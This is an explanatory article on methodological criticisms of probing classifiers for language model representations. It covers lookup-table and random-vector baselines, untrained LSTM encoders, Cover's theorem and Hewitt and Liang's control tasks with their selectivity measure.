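# Criticisms of probing classifiers for language model representations: baselines, control tasks and random embeddings

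## What a probing classifier is and what its accuracy was taken to show

A probing classifier, also called a probe or diagnostic classifier, is a small supervised model trained to predict a property of a text from the internal vectors of a larger neural network. The larger network is usually an already trained language model or translation system. The property is usually one that linguists have long annotated, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2022), traces it to two papers from 2015 and says researchers adopted it mainly because neural networks are opaque. Some older translation systems used explicit syntactic categories. Networks trained end to end are not given such categories, and researchers wanted to know whether the networks learned them anyway.

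Researchers still use probing classifiers, now on newer networks than those they first studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes on the hidden states of two open-weight language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Since 2018, researchers have disputed what a good probe score shows about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the warning that a high score may reflect the capacity of the classifier.

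### The procedure

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) includes the sentence "Soon she was running the office" with a part-of-speech tag for each word: adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, participle, determiner and noun. A probing experiment on a corpus of sentences tagged this way has four steps.

1. The experimenters take a trained model and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
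2. They run the annotated sentences through the model and record the vector it computes for each word at some chosen layer. This vector is the word's representation.
3. They train a classifier on the pairs of vector and tag.
4. They apply the classifier to sentences that played no part in its training and report the share of words it tags correctly.

Zhang and Bowman recorded a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word in a corpus of roughly 50,000 sentences. Their probe was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer between the vector and the tags. A linear probe has no hidden layer, only a single linear map. With either probe, the model's weights must be frozen. Otherwise, training on the tags would change the weights to encode them, and the score would describe a different model from the one under study.

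A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. Static word vectors, such as GloVe and fastText, assign one fixed vector to each type, so "running" has the same vector in "running the office" as in "running water". A network that reads the whole sentence computes a separate vector for each token. A probe may therefore predict a tag correctly because the vector reflects the token's role in its sentence, or merely because it identifies the word type.

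Belinkov sets out the parts of the experiment in a notation that keeps them separate. The original model is a function $f: x \mapsto \hat{y}$ from inputs to outputs, and it learns from an original dataset $D_O = \{x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\}$. Its representation of the input at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe is a second function, $g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$, where $z$ is the property of interest, and it learns from a probing dataset $D_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$. What the experimenter reports is

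$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P),$$

a performance measure such as accuracy. It has four arguments. Someone who concludes from it that "the model encodes part of speech" credits $f$ with a number that also depends on the probe, on the data behind the model and on the annotated corpus.

### The tasks and the models

Part-of-speech tagging is the most common probing task and among the easiest. Zhang and Bowman also used combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) supertagging, which assigns each word a category, or supertag, that specifies what the word combines with. The supertag of "the" in the example is NP/N, which means that it takes a noun on its right and yields a noun phrase. "Soon" is S/S because it takes a sentence and yields a sentence. Their corpus has 1,327 supertags, compared with about 45 part-of-speech tags, and a correct sequence of supertags leaves few possible parses of the sentence.

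Dependency tasks concern pairs of words. In the example, "she" and "office" both depend on "running", as its subject and object respectively. In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts which word a given word depends on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) treats this task as more complex than tagging. In dependency labelling, the experimenter supplies both words and the probe predicts only the relation between them.

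*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts eight tasks of this kind into one format, called edge probing. Each example consists of one or two spans of text and a label. For the spans "running" and "the office", the label would be the semantic role of the thing acted on, and for the single span "office" it would be the tag for a noun. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come through them. It pools these vectors into vectors of fixed length and passes the result to a two-layer perceptron. Tenney and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall.

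Two models, ELMo and BERT, recur in this literature. ELMo is a language model built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word, updating an internal state. It has two LSTM layers, which run in both directions, on top of a lexical layer that computes each word's vector from its characters alone. BERT is a Transformer, a network in which each layer recomputes each position's vector from those of the other positions. Its developers trained it to fill in masked words and to predict whether one passage follows another. Tenney and colleagues probed versions with 12 and 24 layers.

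### The original case for accuracy

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) stated this reasoning early and explicitly in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* They trained LSTM translation systems on transcribed TED talks, froze them, and trained an MLP probe to predict tags from the vectors, treating the probe's accuracy "as a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". On hand-annotated Arabic, the probe reached 93.66% when the translation system built its word vectors from characters and 80.31% when it had one learned vector per word. A dedicated Arabic tagger reached 95.1%. The translation systems had never been given tags, and the probe's only input was the frozen vectors. It seemed to follow that the vectors contained the tag information and that learning to translate had put it there.

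The first half of that inference is hard to fault, but the second needs more evidence, because a vector could support accurate tagging for reasons that have little to do with training.

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) argued for probing vectors that represent whole sentences. Such vectors had usually been tested on applied tasks such as sentiment classification, but a system can label a film review correctly without anyone knowing what information it used. A probing task tests for one simple property, such as the tense of the main verb. If the classifier succeeds, they wrote, the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". To limit alternative explanations, they gave each of their ten tasks 100,000 training sentences, with equal numbers in each class. In the tense task, no target verb form occurred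 in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising the tense of particular verbs.

Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe separately on ELMo's context-free lexical layer and on the full model, and based their conclusions on the differences in scores. F1 rose from 80.4 to 93.9 on dependency labelling, but only from 82.1 to 83.1 on one of their two sets of semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant in an event is aware of it). From this pattern across tasks, they concluded that contextual models encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. However, the size of a gain depends on how it is measured. Part-of-speech tagging improved by only 6.3 points, from 90.4 to 96.7, but that removed about two thirds of the lexical layer's errors.

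Belinkov's review collects the terms early researchers used to state such conclusions. They took a good score to show the "quality" of a representation, or that a property was "readable" or "extractable". They took a bad score to show that the property was absent. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, for example, wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues were more cautious and allowed that the property might be present in a form of no practical use. Belinkov complains that these terms often appeared without precise definitions. This mattered because "quality" sounds like a fact about the model alone, while extractability depends on both the vector and the probe.

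Comparisons between models were stronger evidence than single scores. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) trained one system to translate English into Arabic and another to reproduce its English input. The second system copied its input almost perfectly, but a probe on its top layer reached 86.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, against 92.1% for the translation system. The English sentences, architecture and kind of probe were the same, so the difference is good evidence that the training objective affected the representations, but it does not show how much of the 92.1% came from training.

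### Simple probes and complex ones

Early users of the method disagreed about how powerful $g$ should be. Alain and Bengio, who proposed linear probes for networks that classify images, compared probes to "thermometers used to measure the temperature simultaneously at many different locations". The comparison fits a linear map better than a deep network, because a linear map adds less of its own to the reading. Hupkes and colleagues also favored simple probes, because they expected a linear probe to reveal the features the model uses and feared that a more complex one "infers features that are not actually used by the network". Tenney and colleagues also wanted a probe of limited expressive power, but they limited it largely by restricting which vectors the probe receives, and their classifier still had hidden layers.

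Others favored non-linear probes because a network need not store a property linearly. Conneau and colleagues built large training sets so that they could train multi-layer probes with many parameters, in case the vector encoded the property non-linearly. Belinkov and colleagues argued in 2017 that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from good representations. On this view, a linear probe may fail only because it is too weak to extract the property.

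For a while, the choice between a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) seemed to make little practical difference. Belinkov and colleagues found that a linear classifier gave lower scores but similar trends. Conneau and colleagues repeated their experiments with logistic regression, a linear probe, and got results close to those of the MLP. For one encoder trained to translate into French, accuracy on main-verb tense was 87.8% with the linear probe and 89.5% with the MLP. The gap was larger for parse-tree depth (45.7% and 51.7%) and, in general, for the tasks that seemed to need the subtlest linguistic knowledge. So the ranking of representations looked stable even where the scores changed. Belinkov calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and notes that the ranking can reverse under measures other than accuracy, such as the selectivity measure that Hewitt and Liang later introduced.

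### Whether 87.8 is high or low

Belinkov gives the example of an experiment that yields a performance of 87.8. This figure can be judged high or low only by comparing it with something else. Researchers have used or proposed the following comparisons.

| Comparison | How one obtains it | What a better score from the model's representations rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Give every example the commonest label | That the uneven spread of labels accounts for the score |
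| Most frequent tag per word | Look up the tag each word type most often has in the training set | That the usual tag of each word is enough |
| Static word vectors | Train the probe on one fixed, trained vector per word type | That general knowledge about words, without context, is enough |
| Random word vectors | Train the probe on one random vector per word type | That the probe merely memorised labels for word types |
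| Untrained encoder, trained word vectors | Feed trained word vectors to a network with random weights | That word vectors and the architecture suffice, without training of the encoder |
| Wholly untrained model | Leave both word vectors and network random | That the architecture and the probe's own training suffice, with nothing learned from text |
| Upper bound | Take human accuracy, the best published system or a model trained directly on the task | Read from above: a score well below it rules out blaming all the errors on the labels |

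In the 2018 paper by Belinkov and colleagues, a probe on the word vectors of an English–Russian translation system predicted parts of speech with 87.8% accuracy, slightly better than the 87.06% from static word vectors trained separately. But this is poor compared with the 91.95% achieved by giving every word its most frequent tag, or the 95.55% achieved by a model trained directly on the task. Even the higher layers of the translation systems, at about 91 to 92%, only matched the most-frequent-tag baseline. Belinkov and colleagues also pointed out that earlier studies, including their own from 2017, had reported success by comparison with always predicting the most common tag in the whole corpus, which they now called a weak baseline.

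The same paper also reports 87.8% accuracy for a probe on semantic tagging, a task that distinguishes, for example, the reflexive "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" from the emphatic "herself" in "Sarah herself bought a book". The most-frequent-tag baseline scored 82.00% and direct training scored 91.41%. The probe, which used the first layer of the English–French system, was therefore about three fifths of the way from the baseline to direct training.

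In a third case, from Conneau and colleagues, a linear probe scored 87.8% on tense using their encoder trained to translate into French. It scored the same using an average of the fastText vectors of the words in each sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can usually predict it from an average that ignores word order. The encoder may well represent the main verb's tense in particular, but this score isn't evidence that it does.

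A lookup table's accuracy depends on the task and on the amount of annotated data. In Zhang and Bowman's data, assigning each word its most frequent CCG supertag was right only 71.6% of the time, which leaves far more room for context to improve accuracy than part-of-speech tagging does. With 1% of the training sentences, the figure fell to 62.3%. A fair comparison therefore gives the baseline the same annotated sentences as the probe. If a probe scores below the lookup table, the property may still be present in the vectors, because the table has direct access to each word's identity, which the probe must first recover from a few hundred numbers.

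Training the probe on random word vectors tests nearly the same thing as the lookup table. The vectors only distinguish one word type from another, so the probe can learn a label for each type in the training data but has no basis for predicting the label of a new one. Trained static vectors provide that basis, because words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Neither kind of vector reflects the neighbouring words in a sentence. To account for these, Tenney and colleagues let the probe on ELMo's lexical layer also use one word on either side, which closed 72% of the gap to the full model. Using two words on either side closed 79%, so much of what ELMo appeared to add was local context.

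Upper bounds can also mislead. Conneau and colleagues took their tense labels from an automatic parser, checked 200 sentences by hand and found 85.0% of the labels correct, which they reported as the human upper bound. An MLP probe on averaged word vectors scored 89.1%, above that bound. One possible reason is sampling error, since a sample of 200 sentences leaves a margin of about five points either way. Another is that the test labels come from the same parser as the training labels, so a probe can score higher by reproducing the parser's regular mistakes. Conneau and colleagues give this second explanation for the even higher scores of an encoder they had trained to output the parser's trees.

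Baselines with random weights differ in whether they keep trained word vectors. Conneau and colleagues put random encoders over trained fastText vectors, and Tenney and colleagues replaced ELMo's weights above its trained lexical layer with random matrices, so in both cases the probe could still use all the information from text in the trained word vectors. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM was random throughout, but it still mixed each word's vector with those of the words before and after it. Probes on both kinds of network scored much higher than most people would have expected.

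## The objection from untrained encoders

If a probe can tag words accurately from the vectors of an untrained network, then its success on a trained network's vectors is weak evidence that the network learned the tags in training. Zhang and Bowman ran into this objection while comparing four training objectives to find which teaches an LSTM the most syntax: language modelling, translation, autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence) and skip-thought (producing a neighbouring sentence). They included an untrained LSTM as a baseline, and probes trained on its vectors also tagged words with high accuracy.

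### An LSTM with random weights throughout

Zhang and Bowman kept the architecture and the genre of text nearly constant, so that differences between models would come from the training objective. They trained the models on 1, 5, 15 or 63 million sentences, mostly news and discussion of news. The translation models used at most 5 million because they needed sentence pairs. Each encoder had two LSTM layers with 500 units in each direction. For the bidirectional language model, Zhang and Bowman trained a forward and a backward model separately and joined their vectors.

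The untrained encoder had the same two layers. Zhang and Bowman drew its weights, including its word vectors, uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set its biases to zero. They made two such encoders, which scored within about a point of each other. The probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained it on all of the annotated training sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1% (a few hundred sentences).

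| Percentage correct | Tags, 100% of data | Tags, 10% | Tags, 1% | Supertags, 100% | Supertags, 10% | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional language model, better layer | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Random word vectors (layer 0 of the untrained LSTM) | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
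| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

The rows for the untrained network give the higher of its two versions. The language model is the one trained on 63 million sentences. Its second layer gave the best part-of-speech scores with 100% and 10% of the data and the best supertagging score with 100%, and its first layer gave the other three. (The version trained on 15 million sentences did very slightly better on part-of-speech tags with all the data, at 97.0%.)

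With all the annotated sentences, the untrained LSTM is only 3 points behind the trained one on part-of-speech tags and 8 behind on supertags. The gap looks larger when measured in errors, since the trained model makes about half as many on both tasks. Still, a researcher who saw only the untrained model's 93.8% on part-of-speech tags, with no baseline, could easily have concluded that the network had learned parts of speech.

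The baselines that use only word types would not have exposed the mistake. A probe on the random word vectors does no better than the lookup table, as expected, but a probe on the untrained LSTM beats the table by 4 points on tags and 14 on supertags. The random layers must therefore be giving the probe information about the rest of the sentence.

Two further comparisons in the same data make it even harder to treat a score as a measure of what a model has learned. A left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than the untrained LSTM's 85.4%. The forward model has presumably learned a good deal about English, but its vector for a word contains nothing about the words to the right, and the supertag often depends on them. The untrained LSTM has learned nothing but reads in both directions. With 1% of the annotated data, the forward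 model leads by 76.2% to 62.0%.

The autoencoders show the same reversal, with every one scoring below the untrained LSTM on both tasks when the probe had all the data, but above it with 1%. Zhang and Bowman conclude that autoencoders learn some structure that helps when annotation is scarce but do not capture rich syntactic features. It also follows that we can't say which of these two encoders represents parts of speech better without specifying how much data the probe is trained on.

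### Memorising the neighbouring words

At each position $t$, an LSTM computes its state from the current word's vector and the previous state,

$$h_t = F(e_t, h_{t-1}),$$

and training consists in adjusting the weights inside $F$. With random weights $F$ is an arbitrary function, but it is still a function of both its arguments. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on the words before it, $h_t$ does too, and the backward LSTM does the same for the words that follow. In "Soon she was running the office", the untrained network's vector for "running" therefore has traces of "was" and "the" in it, scrambled in a way that is the same for every sentence.

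Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe learns to recover the neighbouring words from the untrained encoder's output and memorises which tag goes with each configuration of words. If "running" often appears between "was" and "the" in the training data, the probe can label it a participle, even though nothing in the encoder corresponds to participles. This takes a lot of annotated text. With a few hundred training sentences, most of the configurations in the test set are new to the probe, so memorisation helps little.

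The drop from 93.8% to 74.5% fits this account, and so does a comparison with the random word vectors beneath the untrained LSTM. With 1% of the data, the probe scored 79.5% on those vectors but only 74.5% on the LSTM's first layer, most likely because it had to pick the word itself out of a mixture and had too few examples to learn how. On supertags, for which context matters more, the probe still did slightly better on the LSTM layer than on the word vectors alone.

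Training also improved the word vectors, but the benefit was clear only when the probe had little annotated data. When Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on all the annotated sentences, it scored 90.6% with the best language model's word vectors and 90.2% with random ones. With 1% of the sentences, the scores were 89.7% and 79.5%. Trained vectors help with words that don't appear in the probe's training data, and there are few such words when annotated data is abundant.

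To test their explanation more directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a neighbouring word instead of a tag, using the vector at a position a fixed number of steps away. For "I love NLP" and a shift of −2, for instance, the probe should predict "I" from the vector for "NLP". The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. Every trained LSTM did worse at this than the untrained ones.

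Zhang and Bowman argue from this result that the trained encoders' lead in tagging cannot come from word identity. If it did, the untrained encoders would have been best at tagging, since a probe recovers neighbouring words best from them. That seems right. The result gives less direct support to a second conclusion, that probes on untrained encoders tag by memorising neighbouring words. It shows that a probe can recover the neighbours' identities, but not that the tagging probe uses them. Still, the effect of shrinking the data makes it hard to think of a better explanation.

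The experiment also doesn't show how much the probe memorises when the encoder is trained. A probe can recover neighbours from the language model's vectors too, though less well, so some of its 96.9% may come from memorising. The 1% column helps answer this, since a probe trained on so little data can't memorise much and still reaches 94.8%.

A lower layer can outscore a higher one even in an untrained network, so the difference alone doesn't show that training taught the lower layer about word classes. Belinkov and colleagues found in 2017 that the first layer of a translation system gives better part-of-speech scores than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in most of their trained models. One translation encoder, for example, scored 95.8% on layer 1 and 92.9% on layer 2. But their untrained LSTM scored 93.7% and 90.5%, almost the same difference. They attribute the pattern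 at least partly to stacking LSTM layers, whatever the training objective.

Their word-identity results suggest why. Probes recovered a word's immediate neighbours better from the first layer and tended to recover more distant words better from the second. In untrained stacks of up to four layers, each added layer made the information less concentrated on nearby words. A part-of-speech tag depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, so the lower layer should do better on tags before any training.

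### Random encoders over trained word vectors

The untrained LSTM in these experiments had random word vectors, so all its success came from the architecture and the probe. Most other studies with random encoders kept word vectors trained on text. Conneau and colleagues, who studied sentence vectors, put three kinds of random encoder on top of trained word vectors: a bidirectional LSTM that represents a sentence by its last state, a bidirectional LSTM that takes each unit's highest value across the sentence (max-pooling), and a convolutional network, which combines words within small windows.

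The max-pooling LSTM did well even without training. On top constituents, the task of naming the sequence of phrases directly below the root of the parse tree, it reached 71.8% untrained and 81.9% after training to translate into French. On detecting sentences with two adjacent words swapped, it reached 70.6% untrained and 73.7% after the same training. An average of the same word vectors, which ignores order, stayed near chance on the swapped-word task. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". They could explain part of this. A random recurrent matrix multiplies a word's vector a different number of times depending on where the word is in the sentence, so the result carries some information about position.

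Not every architecture does well without training. The untrained convolutional network scored 47.5% on top constituents, below the 68.1% of the averaged word vectors. Training it to translate raised its score by 30 points, to 77.6%, so the objection is weak for such a network. An untrained baseline is therefore informative only about encoders of the same design, and researchers cannot reuse one from a paper that tested a different design.

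In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested how well an untrained sentence encoder performs when given trained word vectors. They compared it with two well-known trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent is a bidirectional LSTM trained on annotated sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other. SkipThought is a recurrent network trained for about a month to generate the sentences before and after a given one.

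Their three encoders take the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of the words in a sentence and produce a 4,096-dimensional sentence vector $h$.

The simplest is a bag of random embedding projections. It multiplies every word vector by one random matrix $W$ and pools the results by taking their mean or maximum in each dimension:

$$h = f_{\text{pool}}(W e_i), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{D \times d}, \quad W_{jk} \sim U\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\right],$$

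with $d = 300$ and $D = 4096$. Word order plays no part in it.

The random LSTM has InferSent's architecture with random weights, apart from a free choice between mean and maximum:

$$h = f_{\text{pool}}(\text{BiLSTM}(e_1, \dots, e_n)).$$

The third is an echo state network, a type of recurrent network in which only the final read-out ever learns. Its state changes from word to word by

$$\tilde h_i = \phi(W^{i} e_i + W^{h} h_{i-1} + b^{i}), \qquad h_i = (1-\alpha)\,h_{i-1} + \alpha\,\tilde h_i,$$

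where $\phi$ is an activation function, the matrices are random, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old state carries over unchanged. (Wieting and Kiela left out the bias $b^{i}$ and the carry-over, so in their experiments $h_i$ is just $\phi(W^{i} e_i + W^{h} h_{i-1})$.) They ran the network in both directions and pooled its states. What distinguishes it from any other random recurrent network is a constraint on $W^{h}$. Its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms should normally be below 1, so that the influence of earlier words fades and the state depends only on the input.

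### Cover's theorem

Wieting and Kiela expected untrained encoders to work because of a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. A linear classifier is more likely to be able to solve a classification problem if the data points are mapped non-linearly into a space with many dimensions rather than few, provided the points are not densely packed in that space.

The theorem itself is a count. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, placed so that no special alignments occur among them. There are $2^N$ ways to label them with two classes. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

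$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

If $N \le d$, a linear classifier can fit all $2^N$ possible labellings, including meaningless ones. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half of them, and the fraction soon becomes negligible as $N$ increases further. The halfway point is 600 examples with 300 dimensions and 8,192 examples with 4,096 dimensions.

A random projection can make sentence vectors more linearly separable only when it is combined with a non-linear operation. Averaging the projected word vectors just gives $W$ times the average word vector, so all the sentence vectors lie in a 300-dimensional part of the larger space, and a linear classifier can separate only what it could already separate without the projection. Any extra separability has to come from taking the maximum instead of the mean, or from the activation function that Wieting and Kiela sometimes added.

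Cover's count also concerns fitting the training examples, whereas a probe's accuracy is measured on new ones. It explains how a linear probe with few examples and many dimensions can fit labels unrelated to the representation, but it does not explain a high score on test sentences. The probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues have 100,000 training sentences each, many times more than 8,192, so a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions has practically no chance of fitting arbitrary labels. When a random encoder scores well on those tasks, its vectors do have some regular relation to the property. The objection is that this relation need not come from training the encoder.

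### How much training the encoder added

Wieting and Kiela first used ten applied tasks, among them sentiment in film and product reviews, types of question, paraphrase and entailment. A logistic regression on the sentence vectors was the only part that learned anything from them. They took the best random encoder on each task and subtracted its score from that of the trained encoder. InferSent was ahead by 1.7 points on average, and SkipThought was behind by 0.4. (For two tasks the score is a correlation, multiplied by 100, and not an accuracy.)

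The echo state network was the best of the random encoders on eight of the ten tasks, perhaps only because it had more settings to tune. InferSent's lead ranged from zero, on judging whether a sentence is subjective, to 3.4 points, on product reviews. SkipThought's largest loss was 5.5 points, on semantic similarity, but Wieting and Kiela concede that it used older word vectors and might have done much better with newer ones. Choosing the best of three random encoders for each task also gives the random encoders a slight advantage.

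Pooling the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors with no encoder gives an average of 79.9 over the ten tasks. The best random encoders average 82.9 and InferSent 84.5, so random encoders achieve nearly two thirds of InferSent's gain over the word vectors without training the encoder. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing any proposed trained encoder with a random one of the same dimension, because a larger vector gives the classifier more parameters. When they enlarged all the vectors to 24,576 dimensions, random encoders generally improved further, while the extra random projection mostly lowered the scores of InferSent and SkipThought.

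Wieting and Kiela also found a fault in InferSent's published results. Software that processes sentences in batches pads the shorter ones with dummy symbols, and the original InferSent included these symbols when taking its maximum. This changed the vectors of some sentences, and in several datasets the affected sentences belonged mostly to one class, which gave the classifier a cue unrelated to meaning. The original scored 86.3% on product reviews, and the version they trained without the fault scored 83.4%, a difference larger than the average gain from training the encoder.

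Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of language systems at the time came from good word vectors, not better encoders. In an appendix they made the word vectors random too, and the best scores fell by 5.4 points on average, about three times InferSent's average lead. The drop would have been smaller if they had included another of their own results in the comparison. Pooling random 4,096-dimensional word vectors worked better on most of the tasks than sending smaller random vectors through a random encoder. The loss was greatest on classification tasks, where a random vector for a word absent from the training data gives the classifier no useful information. It was smaller on tasks that compare two sentences, since an unfamiliar word that occurs in both still makes their vectors more alike.

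The random encoders were untrained, but they used GloVe word vectors, which had been trained on a very large collection of web text. The small gaps between random and trained encoders are therefore evidence that training the encoder added little to trained word vectors on these tasks, but not that a network with no experience of language does nearly as well as a trained one.

### Tasks on which the random encoders fell behind

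A system can do fairly well on the applied tasks by noticing which words are present. Later in the paper, Wieting and Kiela used the ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, some of which depend on word order. The table below compares seven of these results with those for the max-pooling LSTM of Conneau and colleagues, who used an MLP probe for every task except word content.

| Task | Averaged word vectors (Conneau) | Untrained LSTM (Conneau) | Same LSTM trained to translate (Conneau) | Random LSTM (Wieting) | InferSent (Wieting) | SkipThought (Wieting) |
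|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Number of the subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses in reversed order | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
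| One word replaced by an odd one | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

The tense task is nearly useless for telling trained encoders from untrained ones, because averaged word vectors already score within 2 points of Conneau and colleagues' best LSTM. On the word content task, the untrained LSTM scores 30 points higher than the one trained to translate. Zhang and Bowman's probes also identified neighbouring words more easily from untrained encoders than from trained ones.

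Wieting and Kiela observe that trained encoders had the clearest advantage on tasks that require knowledge of word order, which word vectors alone do not supply. The results support this more strongly for SkipThought than for InferSent, which detected swapped words in 57.3% of cases, compared with 62.9% for the untrained echo state network. Even on these tasks, then, the advantage depends on what the encoder was trained to do. Wieting and Kiela add that knowledge of word order apparently doesn't help much on the applied tasks.

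The results in the last row disagree, and neither group explains why. Conneau and colleagues thought the 73.3% score on odd words was especially telling, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence and information about position should not help. They could not say what the network was responding to or make sense of its mistakes. It classified 83% of the sentences as altered, when only about half were. But Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, which had much the same design and also used trained word vectors, performed at chance on the same task.

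The padding fault may explain the untrained LSTM's 73.3%. In Conneau and colleagues' results, only encoders that take a maximum over the sentence score above 60% on odd words. The LSTM that uses its last state stays between 49% and 56%, trained or not, and InferSent without the fault scored only 53.0%. If padding leaked the answer, the most surprising evidence for useful "priors" in an untrained LSTM was an artifact of batching. Neither group reports testing this, so it remains a guess, but the 73.3% is weak evidence for any claim about architecture.

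Tenney and colleagues probed words and phrases rather than whole sentences, and their random encoder did much worse. They put random orthonormal matrices above ELMo's trained lexical layer. Multiplying by a square orthonormal matrix preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so it loses no information. The average F1 over their tasks was 75.4 for a probe on the lexical layer and 84.4 for one on the full ELMo. The random layers improved on the lexical layer, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's 9-point gain.

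In dependency labelling, a probe on the full ELMo lost only 7 points of F1 as the gap between the two words grew from zero to eight tokens. With the random layers, the probe's score fell rapidly with distance. Random recurrence passes on some information about nearby words, as Zhang and Bowman had found, but learned weights seem necessary for relating words that are far apart.

By the same calculation, the untrained LSTM of Zhang and Bowman achieved just over half of the language model's gain over random word vectors on part-of-speech tags, and nearly two thirds on supertags, when the probe had all the data. The share may be lower for ELMo partly because Tenney and colleagues had less annotated data, which leaves a probe less to memorise. They had about 13,000 training sentences for dependency labelling and about 2,200 examples for one of the proto-role tasks. But they did not vary the amount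 of data, and the two studies also differ in their tasks, scoring and probes.

The table below lists what each study left random.

| Study | Word vectors | Encoder weights | Probe or classifier | Untrained against trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Bowman | Random | Random | MLP | Part-of-speech tags: 93.8 against 96.9 with all the data, 74.5 against 94.8 with 1% |
| Conneau and colleagues | Trained (fastText) | Random | MLP, with logistic regression as a check | Top constituents, max-pooling LSTM: 71.8 against 81.9 |
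| Wieting and Kiela, main experiments | Trained (GloVe) | Random | Logistic regression | Ten applied tasks: 1.7 points behind InferSent, 0.4 ahead of SkipThought |
| Wieting and Kiela, appendix | Random | Random, or no encoder | Logistic regression | 5.4 points below random encoders with trained word vectors |
| Tenney and colleagues | Trained (ELMo's lexical layer) | Random orthonormal | Pooling and a two-layer MLP | Less than 30% of the full model's gain over the lexical layer |

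## Control tasks and selectivity

A comparison with an untrained encoder changes the representation and keeps the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang instead train the same kind of probe on the same trained vectors, but replace the linguistic labels with random ones. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about the representation.

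A probe may predict parts of speech well because the vectors encode them, or because it "just learned the task" from the annotated examples. If the vectors preserve everything about the sentence, both explanations remain possible, because a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Earlier probing papers had mostly acknowledged this uncertainty without resolving it.

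### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type, so "run" has the same label in every sentence. Randomness means that the experimenter draws each word type's label independently, so knowing the labels of some words doesn't help predict the label of another.

Let $V$ be the vocabulary and $\mathcal{Y}$ the label set of the linguistic task. For part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter draws one label $C(v) \in \mathcal{Y}$ for each word type $v \in V$ and then labels every token $x_i$ in the corpus by

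$$y_i = C(x_i).$$

Hewitt and Liang draw from 45 tags, each with a probability equal to its frequency in the real corpus.

Suppose the training data consists of two sentences, "They run the office" and "The run was long", and the test sentence is "The office was noisy". One random assignment of control labels might look like this.

| Word type | Real tag in training | Real tag in the test sentence | Control label everywhere |
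|---|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | – | noun |
| run | verb, then noun | – | determiner |
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| office | noun | noun | verb |
| was | verb | verb | adjective |
| long | adjective | – | determiner |
| noisy | – | adjective | noun |

The probe needs context to tell the verb "run" from the noun in the real task, but not in the control task, where "run" is labelled a determiner both times. On the test sentence in the control task, the probe can label "the", "office" and "was" correctly if it has memorised their labels and can tell from each vector which word it belongs to, but it can only guess the label of "noisy". That word is easier in the real task, since its vector probably resembles the one for "long", and a probe that has learned to label "long" as an adjective may do the same for "noisy".

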